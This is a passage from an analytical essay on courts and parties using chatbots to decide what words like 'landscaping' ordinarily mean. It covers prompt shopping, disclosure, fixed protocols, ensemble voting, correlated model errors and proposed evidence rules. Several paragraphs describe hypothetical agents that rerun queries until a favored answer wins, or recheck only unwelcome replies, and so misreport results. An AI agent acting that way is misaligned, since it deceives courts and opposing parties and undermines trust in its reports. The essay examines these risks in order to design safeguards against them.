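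Lee and Mouritsen, who favor corpus evidence, object that surveys give no privileged access to what speakers know about their language, since a survey answer is only one kind of behavior. They also complain that Tobia ignored the word's context. This is fair, because asking whether a canoe is a vehicle differs from asking whether a ban on vehicles in the park applies to canoes. A vignette supplies the missing context but also gives respondents someone to sympathise with. Lee later took a more conciliatory position with Tobia and Egbert in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning* (2023), which suggests that judges should in some circumstances supplement dictionaries and intuition with both corpus data and surveys. If these sources agree, a flaw in any one of them is less likely to explain the result.

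### What trademark courts do

American courts have long experience with surveys paid for by one side, mostly in trademark cases, where the legal question is often what consumers think a name means. In *United States Patent and Trademark Office v. Booking.com* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether "Booking.com" could be a trademark or was a generic name for a booking service. The company's survey found that 74.8% of respondents considered it a brand name, but 33% said the same of "Washingmachine.com", a control that did not belong to any company. The company won, but Justice Breyer's dissent cited the control as a reason to doubt the survey.

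Without the control, Breyer would have had only the 74.8% figure to argue with. Opponents routinely attack a survey for sampling the wrong people, asking leading questions or lacking a proper control. The expert who presents it must normally file a report disclosing the data considered, and the other side can question the expert under oath. A judge can exclude the survey or give it little weight. A chatbot reply attached to a brief goes through none of these checks unless the court asks for them.

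Trademark practice does less to prevent selective reporting. Federal procedure generally shields the work of consultants who won't testify, so a party can often pay such a consultant to run trial surveys, then file only a later survey that turned out well. The opponent can examine every question in that survey without learning that other surveys were run. The main limits on this are cost and the risk that the opponent's own survey will contradict the result. Neither would deter an agent that sends hundreds of prompts to a chatbot.

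### What a majority decides

Even a perfect survey may not decide the case. Under *contra proferentem*, courts read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, which in insurance is usually the insurer. Suppose 60% of a large sample said that installing a trampoline isn't landscaping and 40% said it is. Snell's lawyer could still cite the 40% as proof that the word is unclear and ask the court to read it in Snell's favor. Criminal law has a similar rule, lenity, under which courts read unclear statutes in the defendant's favor.

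Judges, not surveys, have to decide how large a minority makes a word unclear, and false consensus bias affects that decision. A judge who thinks that 80% of people share his reading, when only 60% do, may see no ambiguity and never apply *contra proferentem*. A chatbot that exaggerates agreement would reinforce that mistake even if it picked the majority's answer. A court that uses a survey to check a chatbot should therefore compare the size of the split as well as the majority's answer.

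## Disclosure, agreed protocols and ensembles

Few people who receive a chatbot's interpretation of a contract will have a survey to compare it with. Other safeguards cover who writes the question, which model answers it, how many times the model is asked and what the other side gets to see.

### Publishing the question and the answer

In Snell's case, Newsom advised anyone who consults a model to publish the questions and replies in full. Waldon and colleagues agree, because without the whole exchange nobody can judge how the context shaped a reply. Disclosure makes an obviously leading question risky, since the other side will read it. It also lets the other side run the question again, which usually exposes a rare reply obtained by luck. But it doesn't show how many other questions the person consulting the model tried first.

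Suppose insurers face a series of disputes in which GPT-4's majority verdict goes against them, and GPT-4 behaves as it did on the 138 insurance scenarios. An insurer's lawyer who tries one wording, picked at random from the nine, gets a "not covered" reply 18% of the time, while one who tries all nine gets at least one such reply up to 96% of the time. Suppose also that each lawyer files one "not covered" reply, or nothing if they don't get one. If one lawyer in ten tries all nine wordings, those lawyers will file up to 37% of the replies that judges see, and if half do, up to 84%. Every filing would contain one question and one genuine reply, so a judge couldn't tell which lawyers had tried all nine.

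In 2022, a federal judge in Florida struck down the rule requiring passengers to wear masks on public transport, partly because of how she read "sanitation". She found two dictionary senses, cleaning something and keeping something clean, and thought that only the second could cover masks. Her corpus search suggested that the first was more common. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, accuse her of cherry-picking definitions and note that two later analyses, by Gries and colleagues and by Choi, reached the opposite conclusion. Critics could respond to her method because she had explained it, but only after she had ruled.

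Pruss and Allen doubt that language models can remove the need to decide which words in a text matter most and how much context is relevant. Someone still has to make those choices under every safeguard discussed here, though disclosure lets other people dispute the ones they can see.

### The five-point checklist

Waldon and colleagues go further than Newsom and recommend five practices to anyone who uses a model in legal interpretation. They say these practices encourage but don't guarantee reliable results. The last column of the table lists what someone determined to shop for a favorable answer could still do while following each one.

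| Practice | What the user does | What a shopper could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Use open models and interfaces | Chooses a model that others can download and run | Test thousands of wordings in private first |
| Document the settings | Records the model, version, date, prompts, full replies and all adjustable settings | Leave out whole sessions |
| Use several models and prompts | Reports the reply to each rewording | Choose which models and rewordings to include |
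| Verify specific claims | Looks up any definition or source that the model cites | Report only the accurate claims that help |
| Recruit experts | Consults linguists, or hires staff who understand language models | Consult several experts and name one |

The list of settings includes some that most users would not think of, such as the maximum length of a reply and how much of the earlier conversation the model's input included. A tight length limit favors a one-word "yes" over a paragraph explaining that "landscaping" has a broad and a narrow sense. Waldon and colleagues advise starting from a blank session, so that no earlier conversation is included.

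The third practice does most to prevent prompt shopping and model shopping. If the insurer's lawyer has to show that several models all answer "no" under several plausible wordings, one favorable combination of model and wording is no longer enough. But the checklist doesn't specify how many models and wordings are enough or who picks them, so a lawyer could try fifty wordings, report only the five most favorable, and still seem unusually careful.

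### Models that change or disappear

Waldon and colleagues put open models first because an opponent cannot re-examine a closed one. The company may change the model, its hidden instructions or both, so a lawyer who records that she asked "gpt-4o" on a certain date cannot be sure of reaching the same model again. The problem is worse on appeal, where judges may review a reply long after the company has withdrawn the model that produced it. OpenAI had already retired the model that favored the second filing in the Famiglios' divorce by the time critics tried to repeat the test.

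With an open model, both sides can keep a copy of the file. They can also record its checksum, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single weight. Years later, an appeal court could confirm that it has the same file and run the question again.

Of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested, GPT-4, the only closed one, came closest to the human answers, and only one open model did nearly as well. A court that insists on open models might therefore get a result that it can check but that is less likely to be right. Open models also make private searches easier, because a party can run one on its own computer and leave no record with anyone else.

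### Fixing the protocol before anyone sees an answer

Suppose Snell and his insurer agree to put the landscaping question to a model. To prevent most kinds of shopping, they would have to settle in advance the model file, the description of Snell's work, the question, the temperature, the number of runs and how to count the replies.

How replies are counted can determine the result. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 a thousand times, most of the replies about the trampoline were some kind of "maybe". Snell's lawyer could ignore those and report that "yes" outnumbered "no" by about 1.6 to 1. The insurer's lawyer could count every reply other than "yes" as a "no" and report that 88% of the replies were against coverage.

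Both sides also have to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a model answers "no" 40% of the time, and the insurer's agent repeats the question until "no" is ahead. With no limit on the number of runs, the agent has a two-in-three chance of succeeding (0.4 / 0.6), and it could then truthfully disclose every run it made. If both sides had agreed on 101 runs, "no" would come out ahead only about 2% of the time.

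If one side announces its protocol in advance, the protocol also has to include something that side cannot control, such as the other side's consent, a neutral author or a random draw. Otherwise, the insurer could rehearse privately, find a wording that produces "no", and then propose a protocol that follows good practice, with that wording, a fixed model, 101 runs and full publication. Even if the insurer kept to this protocol, it would have chosen it after seeing the answers.

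### Drawing the wording by lot

Both sides could write wordings of the question, and a clerk could draw from the pool. Neither side would then control which wording the model gets.

A simple lottery works badly if both sides write loaded questions. Suppose Snell's lawyer supplies five wordings that all produce "yes" and the insurer's lawyer supplies five that all produce "no". Each side then has an even chance of winning, whether the court draws one wording or draws three and takes a majority vote. The procedure treats the parties equally, but its result doesn't show what "landscaping" ordinarily means.

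Each side could have the right to strike out wordings it considers unfair, much as lawyers can remove some potential jurors. One side or the other would probably strike "If not, what would you call it?" and anything that contains a double negative. The clerk could also draw the *model* by lot after both sides have handed in their wordings. A lawyer would then need a wording that works on every model in the draw, which is harder to find than one that works on a known model. Some leading questions might still work, because they could influence many models in the same way.

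A court or an arbitration service could instead adopt one standard question for all disputes, such as "Is this work [term]? Answer yes, no or can't decide." Nobody would write it with a particular case in mind. It might fit some disputes poorly, though. Insurers, who are often in court, would learn how models respond to it and could draft policies accordingly. The parties would still argue over how to describe the work.

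### Complete logs and the right to keep prompts secret

A complete log lists every query, including the ones that gave unhelpful answers. It is the direct remedy for selective reporting, but the person who keeps it can leave things out. For example, a lawyer can log every query she runs on her office computer and leave out the ones she tries on her phone. Having a clerk or an arbitrator run the agreed queries is safer. The parties can still rehearse privately, but they gain little from it if they don't control the final wording.

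Logs are more promising for agents. The software that connects an agent to a model can record each query automatically, and a careful operator can prevent the agent from editing the record. An agent that accepts every "no" and rechecks every "yes" would leave an obvious pattern, even if each query looked fair. But the insurer that receives a completed application won't normally see the log.

Lawyers will resist handing over their discarded prompts, because prompts can reveal strategy. The committee that drafts Ontario's civil procedure rules has faced this objection. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a court could require a party relying on AI output to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to support its claim that the output is valid and reliable. The party would not automatically have to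 disclose its prompts, since lawyer-client privilege arguably protects them, and the judge would decide. Peter Lauwers, the appeal judge who chairs the committee, told Wilbur that a party may keep its prompts to itself, but the court may then refuse to admit the evidence.

Lauwers gives the example that asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues produces a materially different result from asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. The Ontario approach would deal well with that case, because the judge could ask for the prompt behind the evidence and see how the question was worded. It would do less about a lawyer who tried both questions and filed the neutral one because it suited her client. To find out, the judge would have to ask for the prompts she didn't rely on, and her claim of privilege is probably strongest for those.

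Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that only a handful of American courts have decided what part of an expert witness's prompts can enter the record.

### Naming a model in the contract

Arbel and Hoffman foresee "Choice of Model" clauses, which are protocols that the parties agree to before they have a dispute. These clauses limit shopping for a favorable answer once a dispute arises, but they don't limit an insurer's testing of its policy beforehand.

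Such a clause also needs to cover the model's retirement. If a 2024 policy named a closed model and its developer had since retired it, the parties would have to argue about the replacement, and each would know by then which candidates favored its side. They could avoid this by naming an open model and recording its checksum, or by listing substitutes in order. But a frozen model becomes outdated. Ordinary speakers may understand "drone" differently at the end of a long contract than they did at the start. That may be acceptable, because courts usually read a contract's words as people understood them when the parties signed it.

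A prediction market, where people bet on future events, could name a model in the same way to decide disputed outcomes. Traders would have a reason to query the model before betting, and whoever wrote the market's question could test different wordings before publishing it. The traders would be betting partly on how the model tends to answer, which is harmless as long as everyone can run the same tests. If the model is closed and its owner can change it, someone at the company might know its answer before everyone else.

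### What voting can do

An ensemble combines the verdicts from several wordings, runs or models, usually by a majority vote. Suppose three wordings each give the majority verdict 82% of the time, which was GPT-4's average on the insurance scenarios. If their errors are independent, the vote gives the majority verdict with probability

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

If the three always err together, the second and third add nothing and the vote is still right only 82% of the time.

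The table uses the published counts for GPT-4 instead of these assumptions. The middle column shows how often a vote among randomly drawn wordings gives the minority verdict. The last column shows how often someone who knows all nine answers could choose wordings that make the vote come out that way.

| Wordings in the vote | Drawn at random | Picked by a party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 96% |
| 3 | 6% | 51% |
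| 5 | 2% | 9% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

Three random wordings do better than the formula predicts (94% against 91%) because when any of GPT-4's nine wordings dissented, usually only one or two did. In 63 of the 138 scenarios only one dissented, so any panel of three would return the majority verdict. Voting also makes it harder to get a preferred verdict by choosing the wording. A party that could get the verdict it wanted in 96% of scenarios with one wording could get it in about half with three, and in fewer than one in ten with five.

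These figures make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. The party can choose among only nine wordings, whereas a real lawyer could write more. And the zeros in the last row are true by definition, since the nine wordings determine the majority verdict. The table shows how well a small vote predicts a larger one, but not whether either agrees with ordinary speakers.

Voting across repeated runs of one prompt achieves much less. ChatGPT answered "yes" in 68 of Lee and Egbert's hundred runs, but this shows only which answer it was more likely to give to that wording. A single run at temperature zero would usually give the same information. In The Volokh Conspiracy, Lee and Egbert fairly call such replies "the opinion of the one". That objection is weaker against a vote across different models, since different companies train them, partly on different data.

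### Errors that models share

A majority vote among models removes errors that differ from one model to the next, but not errors that the models share. Suppose three models are each right in 82 of 100 cases. In 12 of the cases, something misleads all three, such as a phrase that distracts them from the word that matters, and their remaining errors are independent. The vote will be right in about 87 cases. Adding more models with the same weakness will bring that number close to 88, but can't raise it above 88.

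Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' errors overlap, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, and the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

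Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did models built on the same architecture, which is a reason to include several companies in an ensemble. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two that were each one standard deviation more accurate. They also cite a study by Goel and colleagues that found more similar mistakes in more capable models. A court that picks the three best chatbots may therefore get answers that are less independent than it expects.

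Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent either. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A judge who counted them as two votes would effectively have been relying on a single model.

These questions had known answers and weren't about ordinary meaning. The measure also doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no verdicts, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. For words like "landscaping", researchers would need to measure how often two models misjudge the same case. Two models that are each wrong in 18% of cases will both be wrong in about 3% if their errors are independent, and in 18% if they always err together. The insurance scenarios would be a good place to start because they already have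 human answers.

Shared errors also weaken an agent's common shortcut of asking a second model to check the first one's answer. Kim and colleagues simulated this by letting one model grade others. The graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. If the second model would also overlook the paint in Belinda's bathtub, its approval makes the agent more confident without adding any information about whether the answer is right.

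### Shopping for a panel

Whoever chooses the members of an ensemble can influence its verdict. Suppose ten chatbots answer the trampoline question and four say "no". There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and in 40 of them at least two of the three say "no". An insurer that has already asked all ten can pick one of those 40 panels and describe it as a vote among three leading models. It could even choose three of the four that said "no" and report a unanimous result.

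The same applies to less visible choices, such as whether to give a more accurate model extra weight or how to treat a "can't decide" answer. An ensemble therefore needs the same protections as a single query. The parties have to fix its members and voting rule in advance, or use every model on a list that someone else drew up. Without these protections, an ensemble makes it harder to shop for a favorable result, but also makes such a result look more impressive when a party finds one.

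### Reporting the split

A court could have the expert report the vote count instead of a single answer. If the model answers "covered" for seven of nine wordings of the question and "not covered" for two, the expert would report seven to two. A lawyer could no longer present a narrow result as a clear one, and the judge could treat a divided result as a sign that the text is ambiguous.

This is an improvement, but it gives some parties a reason to search for disagreement instead. Courts usually read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, so a policyholder may need only enough disagreement to make the policy look unclear. GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only five of the 138 scenarios, so a court that treated any disagreement as ambiguity would find it in 96% of them. If the court ignored a single differing answer, it would find ambiguity in 51%. Someone has to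 set the threshold, and it should be the same for every case.

A model's answers can also change with the wording of the question because the model has trouble with "not", not because of the disputed word. Until researchers check whether models' answers split on the same cases that divide ordinary speakers, a split is a good reason not to rely on the model but a weaker reason to call the text ambiguous.

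A unanimous result is no proof of clarity, because models that share a misreading will agree with one another.

### Proposed Rule 707

The United States has no federal rule of evidence written for AI output. The closest is proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability tests for expert witnesses to a machine's conclusions when a party offers them without an expert. According to the law firm Proskauer, the advisory committee on evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026.

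Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Most thought the original term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to move it forward.

The revised draft would require much of what Waldon and colleagues recommend. A party would have to give notice and show, ordinarily through an expert, that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. Under the explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. A single reply from a consumer chatbot would be unlikely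 to meet these tests. If nobody can explain how a system works, the note allows the party to compensate by citing validation studies that show a low error rate. For questions of ordinary meaning, those studies would compare the model's answers with survey results.

However, the rule would rarely apply to such questions. It covers evidence that helps the "trier of fact", meaning the jury, or the judge when there is no jury. The meaning of a statute is a question of law, and judges research the law themselves without following the rules of evidence. The rule would therefore almost certainly not cover Newsom's queries about "physically restrained" or a lawyer's use of a chatbot to prepare an argument.

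It is less clear whether the rule applies to contracts. The judge decides whether a policy is ambiguous, which is also a question of law. If the policy is ambiguous, a jury may hear evidence about what the parties meant, and an insurer might offer a chatbot's reply about "landscaping". The rule could apply if the same reply from a person would count as expert testimony. The insurer could argue that it wouldn't, because nobody needs an expert to explain an everyday word, but Snell's lawyer could respond that the jury doesn't need the chatbot's reply for the same reason.

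The rule may have little to regulate so far. In testimony for a January hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026), a witness reported finding no case in which a party tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. That search would have missed private disputes, where an insurer can quote a chatbot in a letter and no rule of evidence applies.

The rule is also unlikely to take effect soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would not do so for more than three years. Baker Botts reports that in October a panel of experts struggled to tell the committee how to distinguish AI output from ordinary software. By November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

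### Guidance elsewhere

Ontario is closer to adopting a rule. Its committee has sent revised proposals to the province's attorney general. In Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), a member of the drafting subcommittee still expected the final text imminently as of mid-November 2026. The proposals put out for consultation included a separate process for AI output in expert reports. A linguist's ensemble of prompts would probably appear in such a report. The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected that courts can already deal with AI evidence under existing rules. The proposals concern evidence that parties submit, so they too would largely not apply to a judge's own queries.

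Rules for judges have mostly dealt with dangers other than unstable or manipulated answers. In November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee that will develop safeguards and ethical standards for the use of AI in courts. The court lists privacy, confidentiality and cybersecurity among the risks, and accuracy and fairness as broader aims. The committee could add a requirement that judges disclose their queries to the parties before ruling, so that a litigant could respond with a different wording. In England and Wales, as Waldon and colleagues note, the judiciary has cautiously approved the use of AI in writing opinions. That approval doesn't settle whether judges should give any weight to a chatbot's answer about what a disputed word means.

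### Asking for arguments instead of a verdict

Waldon and colleagues propose a "dialectical" use of models, in which the judge asks for the best arguments on each side and then decides, rather than asking the model for a verdict on meaning. They tried this by asking Ministral to argue both sides of whether "physically restrained" requires tangible force. They also asked for a definition to go with the argument that it doesn't, and Ministral gave one that covers people confined to a particular place or situation.

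Some of the output was useful. Ministral's output included the point that speakers contrast physical restraint with verbal or psychological restraint, which suggests that "physically" adds meaning to the phrase. Other output, such as the invented dictionary entry, was plainly bad. The judge has to check each factual claim and decide whether each example sounds like normal English, as with a law clerk's suggestions. Waldon and colleagues observe that no judge could justify a ruling by citing what a clerk said.

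This removes the usual reason for prompt shopping, because the reply contains no verdict to quote. Variation between runs and models becomes helpful, since a second run may produce an argument that the first did not. The method also works with closed models, because a later change to the software doesn't affect the quality of an argument already produced. A judge who has to ask for both sides is also less likely to stop at the first reply that matches a hunch.

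A model may argue one side more fluently than the other, and a judge may mistake the better-written argument for the stronger one. Waldon and colleagues also suggest that a judge could then ask a model to evaluate the competing analyses. This would bring back the model's verdict and its sensitivity to wording, so a judge who wants to avoid those problems should skip this step.

The method also needs a person to make the decision. An agent filling in another landscaper's insurance application has to tick "yes" or "no" beside the question about playground equipment, and it can't determine which from two good opposing arguments about a ground-level trampoline. It could show both arguments to the landscaper, or describe the trampoline on the form and ask the insurer whether it counts.
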